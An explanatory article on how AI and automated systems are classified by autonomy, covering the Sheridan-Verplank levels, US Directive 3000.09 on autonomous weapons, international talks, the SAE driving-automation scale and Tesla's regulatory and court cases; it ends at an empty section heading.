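# Classifying AI systems by degree of autonomy: autonomous, semi-autonomous, component and dormant systems

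## What the four categories mean and where they come from

Regulators, companies and researchers sort AI systems by how much they do without a person, so that the systems most in need of oversight get it. Four labels come up in this work. An autonomous system acts without anyone approving each step, while a semi-autonomous system does part of a job and leaves a decision to a person. A component is a model or program that works inside a larger system, and a dormant system is off but could be started again. More than one label can apply to the same system.

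A system can fit more than one category, as does the software that picks which products a shopper sees first on an online marketplace. Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, classes systems partly by autonomy. At the low end, according to Yekaterina Khamidullina's summary of the law, "the algorithm merely prepares decision options for a human". This fits the recommender, because the shopper decides whether to buy. At the high end, the country's digital ministry puts "fully autonomous solutions", in a statement carried in Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan*. This arguably fits too, because nobody at the marketplace approves the ranking before it goes out, and the shopper will never scroll down to the product in four-hundredth place. *Digital Compliance 2026*, a Chambers guide for businesses, lists recommender systems first among the law's grey areas, under the heading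 "Autonomy Trap". The same recommender is also a component of the marketplace's website, and if the company keeps last year's version on a server, ready to restart, that copy is dormant.

The choice of label matters because legal duties depend on it. According to LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a statutory definition determines what a law covers and what an agency may enforce, and it can give particular groups rights or obligations. For example, the think tank interface observes that as vehicles become more autonomous, the law shifts responsibility from drivers toward manufacturers and software developers.

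*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes that companies score the AI agents they build for themselves (systems that plan and act over several steps) on twelve dimensions, including autonomy. An agent that needs a person for every action scores low on autonomy, one that acts while a person can intervene scores medium, and one with no real-time oversight scores high. A single high score on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, where the recommended controls include validation by an outside party. The bottom tier calls for little more than documentation, audit logs and basic supervision. Even an assistant that needs approval for every action is placed in the top tier if it has long-term memory, because the rubric scores that as high.

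Any such label is a proxy for what the regulator cares about, and the two can stop matching. LawAI calls this "governance misspecification". One of its examples is the American export controls of the 1990s, which covered "high-performance computers" above a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers kept getting faster, and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Vague labels can fail even when the technology hasn't changed. *Lost in Definition*, a brief on the term "agentic AI" from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes vendors calling basic automation an "agent" to make it sound more advanced, and marketing powerful tool-using systems as simple assistants, which lets those systems avoid scrutiny.

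### Automation, autonomy, capability and permission

Automation means handing a function to a machine. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone lets it do so unsupervised. Authorised autonomy is how much a system's operator allows it to do without a person's approval.

A system's ability to run unattended, the range of tasks it can do and what it is permitted to do can vary independently. A dishwasher runs for two hours with nobody in the kitchen, but it can do almost nothing except wash dishes. A strong language model may be able to negotiate, write and send a contract, while the firm using it permits only drafts. CSIS wants defence agencies to record permission separately, by asking what each system can initiate alone and what requires human approval.

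*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) draws a similar distinction between two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the degree to which something operates without outside help, and the paper's example is a Roomba vacuuming a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover had little of because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. Self-sufficiency is close to capability, and self-directedness is close to authorised autonomy. Making a machine more self-sufficient usually takes engineering, but an operator can often make it more self-directed by changing a setting.

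Learning is also separate from autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare agents on five dimensions and keep autonomy separate from "learning and adaptation". A system that learns every day may still need a person to approve each action, and a fixed program can run unsupervised for years.

Three phrases describe a person's role in supervising a system. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, but the system acts without waiting for approval. When the human is out of the loop, nobody supervises in real time, although someone may read the logs later.

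All three describe an arrangement, and the person in it may contribute nothing even when the arrangement is fully in place. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Parasuraman and Riley's review of how people use and misuse automation linked overreliance to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Nominal oversight is supervision that exists on paper but seldom changes what the system does. A clerk who approves four hundred recommendations an hour is in the loop by definition, but probably shows automation bias and provides only nominal oversight.

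### The ten levels of 1978

The practice of grading machines by level goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which studied how people at the surface control vehicles and mechanical arms that search for and recover objects under water. They did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such a demanding environment, so they looked at options between manual control and full autonomy. One was supervisory control, in which a person allocates tasks to a machine and then monitors it. Their scale listed ways an operator and a computer might share a decision.

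Johnson and colleagues reproduce the short version that most later writers use. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 4 it "suggests one alternative", and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion "if the human approves". At level 6 it gives the person "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

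Level 5 corresponds to the human in the loop, and level 6 roughly to the human on the loop. The step between them is bigger than one point suggests, because an action at level 5 needs the person's approval, while at level 6 it goes ahead if the person doesn't respond. From level 7 upward, the person learns of an action only afterwards, and may never learn of it at levels 8 and 9, where the computer reports only on request or at its own discretion.

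The short version describes only what the computer does. Sheridan and Verplank's original three-page table had one column for what the person does and another for what the computer does, with arrows showing how each depended on the other. The original title also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant full autonomy over one decision. Later researchers extended the scale to whole systems and to teams of people and machines. Sheridan remarked years afterwards that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

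Stretching the scale creates a problem that careful wording cannot fully remove, because a system's level depends on how someone defines the task. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars run by the American defence research agency. The cars that finished were fully autonomous on the course but could not have made a trip to buy groceries. Some of the cars that failed could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so one might call them semi-autonomous. If the task is redefined as following an empty road, the same cars become fully autonomous. Nearly any machine qualifies if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues conclude, persuasively, that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation. This is awkward for regulators, because whoever writes the task description has a large influence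 on the label.

The middle of the scale is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a machine at about level 6, which finds the options, selects an action and starts it. Its level makes it semi-autonomous. But it is fully autonomous if autonomy means self-sufficiency, because it performs all of the task work, and it has no autonomy if autonomy means self-directedness, because it does that work only at a person's direction and initiative.

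### Why one number misleads

In the best-known correction, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each kind to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and the paper warns that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

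A bank's fraud monitor, for example, might read every transaction without any employee seeing the raw data. It scores each transaction for suspicion and shows a clerk the fifty most suspicious every morning. For each of these, it proposes freezing the account. It freezes the account and writes to the customer only after the clerk agrees.

The decision to freeze an account sits at level 5, in the middle of the scale, while gathering and analysis run near the top. A person controls the outcome only for the fifty accounts the clerk sees, though someone who saw only the 5 would conclude that a person controls it for every account. The scoring had already settled that nobody would look at the hundred thousand accounts ranked lower. The 5 is therefore fairly reassuring about the risk that innocent customers will lose access to their money (assuming the clerk reads the cases), but close to useless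 for judging the risk of missed fraud. Johnson and colleagues raise the general problem by questioning whether the levels are even in order. Fetching options seems to carry less power than choosing among them, but if the fetcher can filter the options and the chooser has no other way of finding out what they were, it is no longer obvious who holds the power.

Johnson and colleagues argue that the 2000 model, with its four scales, shows that the functions differ but ignores how the person and the machine depend on each other while they work. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in a text on STS Roundtable, objects that the refined version still presents full automation as the goal. He also objects to the single scale's assumption that more automation must mean less human control. A spell-checker that marks every doubtful word automates a lot of reading but leaves every decision to the writer.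 These are fair criticisms of the model as a guide to design, but the four-way split still seems more useful for oversight because it shows at which stage a person is missing. Single scales are still used in driving and other fields, probably partly because a single number is much easier to write into a rule.

### Four categories, three questions

An autonomous system carries out a given action without a person approving each instance, and each scheme defines which action that is. A semi-autonomous system does part of the task but leaves a defined decision or duty to a person. Both terms describe how a person and a machine divide the work.

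"Component" instead describes where a piece of software sits. A component works inside a larger system and has no separate user or task of its own. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) describes a system as a set of interrelated components built for a purpose, and cites an international technical report that defines an AI-based system as any system "including one or more components implementing AI". By that definition, one small model makes a whole airport scheduling program AI-based. The definition doesn't specify how much the model or the program does without a person.

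"Dormant" describes a system's operating state. A dormant system is not running, but someone could start it, or it could start itself, without any rebuilding. The term does not indicate what the system would be allowed to do once it was running.

The labels can overlap. In the bank example, the scoring model is a component and the monitor around it is semi-autonomous. When the bank switches the monitor off for the weekend, the monitor is both dormant and semi-autonomous. Only "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" exclude each other, and only for the same action. An inventory that made staff choose only one of the four labels would lose information, sometimes the most important information. For example, a paused agent with authority to make payments would be recorded as "dormant", with no mention of that authority.

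As of December 2026, no law or standard appears to use all four categories together in one scheme. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) traces nearly all legal definitions of AI to four families. One, from the OECD, emphasises capability and autonomy. Another, from the American Algorithmic Accountability Act, sets its scope by the effect on decisions. These definitions mainly determine what counts as AI or as an automated decision system, rather than sorting the systems that qualify.

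Kazakhstan's law comes closest to this four-category scheme. The text on zakonpravo.kz divides systems by "the degree of independence in decision-making and the impact on the user", and separately by risk, with the system's owner assigning the risk class. Mondaq lists a third division, by whether the mode of operation is open, closed or local. None of the three divisions is based on whether a system is part of a larger one or whether it is switched on.

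## Weapons: who selects the target

A rule about autonomy has to specify which action it covers. In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's rule for weapons, that action is selecting a target and attacking it. The directive is an internal policy, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, that governs how the armed forces design, test, buy and use weapons with autonomous functions.

The Department of Defense's current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose targets and engage them (use force against them) without further operator input. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system works the same way but lets operators stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator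 has selected.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must choose what to attack, but the weapon may do nearly everything else by itself. It can find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself through the final approach.

Technical sophistication therefore has little bearing on the label. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives two examples. Israel's Harpy drone was arguably autonomous in the early 1990s because it could find and destroy enemy radars on its own. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 were more sophisticated. They could recognise and rank targets with onboard computer vision and keep flying after losing radio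 contact, but they were semi-autonomous because operators had selected the final target groups on their screens.

The two main definitions overlap. An autonomous weapon *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one the military *intends* to use only on targets an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose users have orders not to let it, fits both. The directive settles such cases by intended use more than by capability. Under its flow chart, a weapon skips senior review if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

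### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive requires realistic testing and a legal review for every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous ones. Each weapon's design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. A 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations.

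A weapon classified as autonomous needs an additional senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. It needs a second approval before it enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions off.

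Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and that target only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

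Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *Noteworthy* (2023) that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new and lacks the condition that the attack be sudden or massed. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Since 2023 any one of the senior officials can ask for a waiver, whereas the old text named them jointly. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver it grants.

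The directive does not cover mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. Excluding mines is odd by the directive's own test, since nobody selects the particular vehicle that sets one off. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the policy, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber capabilities and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A program that selects and disables enemy servers by itself is therefore exempt from the directive.

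The part of the military that wants a weapon first decides how to label it. According to Scharre, no step in the buying process under the 2012 version forced anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review, and it wasn't clear whom to ask. The 2023 revision requires officials to document any claim to an exemption before development and again before fielding. It also created a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague process into a usable procedure without adding major new limits. That seems right, and a service can classify its own weapon as semi-autonomous without consulting the working group.

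### Three weapons and their modes

A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it. Nobody steers the missile after launch, but the pilot selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous. The directive gives "fire and forget" munitions as an example of the category.

Some missiles lock on only after launch, when the seeker switches on and homes in on what it finds. These also count as semi-autonomous, as long as crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the selected target. The label therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile. A crew that fires at a lone warship in open ocean has in effect selected that ship, but if it fires into a crowded strait, the seeker may determine which ship the missile hits.

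Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, has several modes with different degrees of autonomy. In an automatic mode, it selects incoming missiles and fires at them unless someone intervenes, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. When the crew selects each target, it works as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the radar, launchers and missiles are the same.

Under the 2023 text, a weapon with even one autonomous mode loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. A ship that uses Aegis only to defend itself against missile attack would still skip the senior review, under the separate exemption for defending crewed vessels. Commanders would need specific approval before using the automatic mode to attack targets that threatened nobody nearby. The defensive exemption is also limited to "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. Scharre's examples are aircraft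 and vehicles, which often have people inside.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike, and then usually destroys itself in the attack. It is autonomous if its operator chooses only the area and the kind of target and the drone does the rest, as with Harpy. Because such an attack isn't defensive, the weapon needs senior review. Russia's V2U may be a recent example. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the V2U the closest anyone has come, but hold that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish.

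Disputes over who selected a target are difficult to settle from outside, because someone who watches a drone hit a convoy cannot tell whether a person chose that convoy beforehand. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to an operator. Just Security recounts that some analysts concluded the drones were fully autonomous, while the manufacturer, STM, maintains that a human operator performs the strikes.

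One drone can also fall into all three categories, depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised autonomous. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would make it semi-autonomous. If a customer removed both the approval and the supervision, the same drone would be autonomous. Moving from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised is the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

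A weapon is classified as semi-autonomous even if its operator has five seconds for each target and always presses "yes". The directive requires training and controls that operators can easily understand to prevent such nominal oversight, but the classification stays the same if these measures fail.

Losing radio contact mid-flight can change who selects the target. Some versions of the Switchblade 600, another American loitering munition, can keep pursuing a target after the link drops, but they remain semi-autonomous because an operator has already selected it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start selecting new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version does not state this requirement. A drone built to select new targets after losing contact would presumably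 count as having an autonomous mode and need review anyway, so the practical difference may be small.

### How narrowly the operator describes the target

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets instead of a single one. The size and description of the group matter, because if "every enemy vehicle in the province" counted as a group, nearly any autonomous weapon could pass as semi-autonomous.

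The 2012 directive didn't define "specific target group", and Scharre says the term caused considerable confusion. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. It excludes a general class or type, such as "a particular model of tank". Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision. A drone sent to attack the eight tanks that an officer has just seen on a certain road is semi-autonomous, but it is autonomous if the officer sends it to attack any tank of that model in the valley. The drone and its software could be identical in both cases, and it might hit the same eight tanks.

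The Just Security article criticizes the directive for not making clear how tightly bounded a group must be, and suggests that a description like "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad. The glossary already rules out that description. The article's other example is harder to resolve. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The question is whether the drones may then hunt down the tanks one by one.

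The answer should depend on whether the drones can tell those tanks from others. If they have tracked each tank since the officer's decision, they are still attacking what the officer selected. But if they have only a picture of a tank and a search area, they are attacking a type of target, and the weapon is now working as an autonomous one. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to break off an attack or ask for further input if it can't complete the attack in line with its operator's intentions. But it doesn't specify whether a group still exists after its members have separated, which the department could clarify in one sentence.

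### When a weapon waits

Under the definition, a weapon's classification depends on human involvement after activation. Even if an operator carefully chooses the search area, the kind of target and the time limit, those choices do not make the weapon semi-autonomous, because they come before activation.

Suppose a crew activates a loitering munition at six in the morning and it finds its first target at noon. It was an autonomous weapon for all six hours, even though it only circled and searched. An identical munition in a crate is dormant because nobody has activated it. It still has a classification, because officials must classify a weapon before development and again before fielding, according to what it would do if activated. Inactive software agents raise a similar question about how to classify them, but they often haven't been through such a review.

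A long wait also makes the human decision less reliable. Trucks that carry soldiers at dawn may carry refugees by noon. The directive's 2012 text required weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe that matched the commander's intentions, and the 2023 revision added a geographic area. Scharre takes these requirements to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so the limits depend on the commander's intentions. Mines can wait for years and would probably fail even this test, but the directive excludes them.

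The definition also doesn't specify who or what activates the weapon. If a program launched the munition, the last human decision might have come days earlier.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also required annual reviews after that, because AI capabilities are changing so quickly. Its general aim is to speed up military use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable" and to respect the chain of command. It does not prescribe a new definition of an autonomous weapon.

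The deadline fell in early September. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the department had issued the update, and the 2023 text remained the latest published version. The department could have revised it without a public announcement, although the law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change. Meanwhile, the department has continued with its plans for using such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo about setting up a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

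Critics were already worried before June. In January, Hegseth had issued a memorandum on adopting AI faster. Human Rights Watch objected in March, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), that the memorandum had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment, and it urged governments meeting in Geneva to push back. The department was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance.

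The Pentagon's public answer addressed such concerns in general, not Human Rights Watch in particular. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a department official as saying that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

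That may describe current practice, but not the directive, which has a category for weapons that attack without further input and a procedure for approving them. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. It says "human judgment" means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. Human Rights Watch's charge is uncertain too. The directive still contained the human-judgment requirement, the department was still citing the directive in June, and the January memorandum didn't necessarily cancel the requirement by leaving it out. But the official's reply did not explain what the memorandum had changed.

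Some senators want to put part of the policy into law, where the department couldn't change it alone. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, so it would put a vague phrase from the directive into law.

### Is targeting software a weapon?

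The proposals for the update have concentrated on what happens before launch. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that people still apply the directive to the object that delivers the force, such as a drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into the software that directs it. Their main example is Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield management system, which combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. It helps coordinate a force that uses around 400 types of drone. People still decide whether to attack, but Bondar and Mande expect such software to soon select targets and order strikes without a person in between.

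They would therefore redefine an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. Targeting software would then count as a weapon system rather than a component that supports one.

The present text leaves a gap. A program could pick out a truck and send a drone to destroy that specific truck, without any person selecting the target. The drone on its own looks much like a homing missile, since it attacks one assigned target. The program on its own carries no explosives, and the directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapon systems. A careful reviewer could catch this under the existing rules, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person", so the drone's target did not come from an operator. But the reviewer would have to examine the drone and the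 program together, and the definition doesn't ensure that. The proposal would, which is a good reason to adopt it.

Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This is broader than their formal definition, which works better. Read literally, it includes a program that summarises intelligence reports for an officer, who then chooses the target. Such a program can contribute to a disaster. NOTUS reports that in the war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. But the remedy for bad information is better checks on information, and a category that included every tool in the chain would no longer single out the ones that select targets.

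The Just Security article proposes smaller changes, which would keep the current definitions, clarify what counts as a target group, and explain where newer uses of AI belong. One of these uses is "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for systems that plan and carry out military tasks in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Under the target-selection test, a weapon would remain semi-autonomous if such a system only proposed actions, but not if it also ordered the strike. The article also predicts that autonomy will spread across networks of connected platforms, which would make it hard to identify the one "weapon system" that needs a label.

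### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban. The United States does not support one, and argued in 2018 that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

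In 2017 a formal group of government experts took over the talks, and it has since considered proposals for political declarations and for regulation. According to Just Security, the group was still discussing draft text, including definitions, in 2025. In November 2026 the governments meeting in Geneva decided to start drafting international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted making such rules binding.

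Governments have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and they describe the human role in different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A commander could probably satisfy all three in the same way, but none specifies which decision a person has to make. Two governments could sign a ban on autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether it covers a drone sent to hunt one model of tank.

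## Cars: the line between assisting a driver and replacing one

Governments have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, but carmakers and their regulators mostly share one scale for driving automation, known as J3016. Its current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving features into six levels by how a person and a system divide the driving task. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres such as overtaking. It doesn't include choosing the destination, so a robotaxi can do the whole task even though its passenger decides where to go.

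| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the car asks | Limited conditions |
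| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

A feature's operational design domain is the set of limited conditions its maker built it for, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, areas and times of day. The domain matters as much as the level. Driverless airport shuttles reached level 4 decades ago because they run on closed tracks, while a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore warns against treating the levels as a ranking.

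If a feature fails or leaves its domain, a person or the system has to keep driving or bring the car to a safe stop. The standard calls this the fallback. At level 4 the car must be able to do this alone, even if everyone inside is asleep, perhaps by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights.

Levels apply to features, so one car can have several. It might offer level 2 assistance on motorways, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 valet parking, and it is at level 0 when the driver turns them all off. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards a level because it acts only briefly.

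### Fifteen seconds on a motorway

At level 2 the car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3 the person can stop watching, but must respond if the car alerts them. SAE International compares this alert to a fire alarm, which people notice without having listened for it.

Suppose two cars, one level 2 and one level 3, are travelling at 54 km/h in heavy motorway traffic. At a crash 225 metres ahead, a police officer is waving traffic onto the hard shoulder. At that speed, each car would reach the officer in 15 seconds. A woman sits at the wheel of the level 2 car, and a man in the level 3 car is writing an email.

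| Time | Level 2 car | Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds: flashing lights come into view | The car steers and keeps its distance. The woman must notice the lights and decide what to do. | The car drives and watches the road. The man may keep writing. |
| 2 seconds | She sees the officer and brakes. The car may not have recognised him, and needn't warn her. | The car detects a situation it can't handle, asks the man to take over and starts to slow down. |
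| 2 to 8 seconds | She steers towards the shoulder. | The car is still driving. The man's duty is to respond. |
| 8 seconds | She follows the officer's signals. | He takes the wheel and becomes the driver. |
| 12 seconds, if he hasn't responded | Not applicable | The car switches on its hazard lights and begins to stop in its lane. |

If the woman had spent the first eight seconds on her phone, she would have neglected her role from the start. If the man had done the same, he would have done nothing wrong for the first two seconds, but would then have had to respond promptly.

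The standard requires a level 3 car to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it issues a takeover request. The ten-second wait in the table comes from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The stop at the end doesn't make the car level 4, because a feature that can stop safely in most situations is still level 3 if it sometimes needs a person to take over.

Level 3 fits awkwardly into a division between autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Nobody checks the car's manoeuvres while it drives, but a person still has a duty to take over. The standard avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people use it for everything from level 1 to level 5.

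### The maker's intention decides the level

SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". No set of tests could establish a feature's level conclusively, so the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what the manufacturer tells users to do. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. A prototype designed for level 4 is level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

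A car can therefore drive well for hours and still be level 2. TechSpot reports that for some Tesla owners, including a full-time Uber driver, the distinction between assistance and autonomy matters less and less in everyday use. But a thousand uneventful miles don't show that a car will handle the next hazard, or warn its driver if it can't. The driver also needs to know before setting off whether to watch the road, and a label based on intent can settle that.

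The company choosing the label has an interest in the result, because a level 2 label lets it sell a feature that does most of the driving while the customer keeps the duty to supervise. Marketing can also make the boundary between assisting and replacing a driver less clear. New Atlas places Tesla's system at "Level-2/2+", although the standard does not allow fractional levels because they leave unclear who has to do what.

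### Tesla's names and Tesla's label

Tesla calls its most advanced driver-assistance package Full Self-Driving, or FSD, and describes it as level 2. In October 2025 NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency, began investigating FSD manoeuvres that break traffic laws. The agency listed 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. In its summary, reproduced by the Center for Auto Safety, it says a level 2 driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws.

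In a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency has moved the case to an engineering analysis, which Gizmodo describes as the last step before it recommends a recall or other action. As many as 3.2 million vehicles could be affected. Regulators can evidently treat the software as defective even though it is classified as level 2.

The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" suggested a higher level than the label. From 2021 Tesla's website advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which is a fair description of level 4. The California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that both names were misleading and unlawful (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge described Tesla's naming as part of an "unlawful tradition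 of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It dropped "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing, and the DMV accepted this as sufficient (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The case was about whether customers could tell what their role was, and the software stayed at level 2 throughout.

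A Florida case tested how far that role protects the manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee admitted he had been distracted. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people (Fortune, 2025).

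In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee was plainly the driver on SAE International's scale, but the jury's decision to hold Tesla partly responsible seems reasonable, because a product that depends on constant attention can be defective if its design or marketing encourages inattention.

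The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total to roughly $170 million.

It can be hard to establish what the driver and the system were each doing in a crash. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Federal filings list three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was engaged (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*), but redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

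Tesla also operates cars designed to replace the driver. In October 2026 NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition which alleges that Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones. Its notice describes them as having an "Automated Driving System", SAE International's term for levels 3 to 5. The fleet includes the Model Y, which Tesla also sells to the public with level 2 FSD, so a pedestrian might not be able to tell whether a passing Model Y needs a driver.

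### Can people take over in time?

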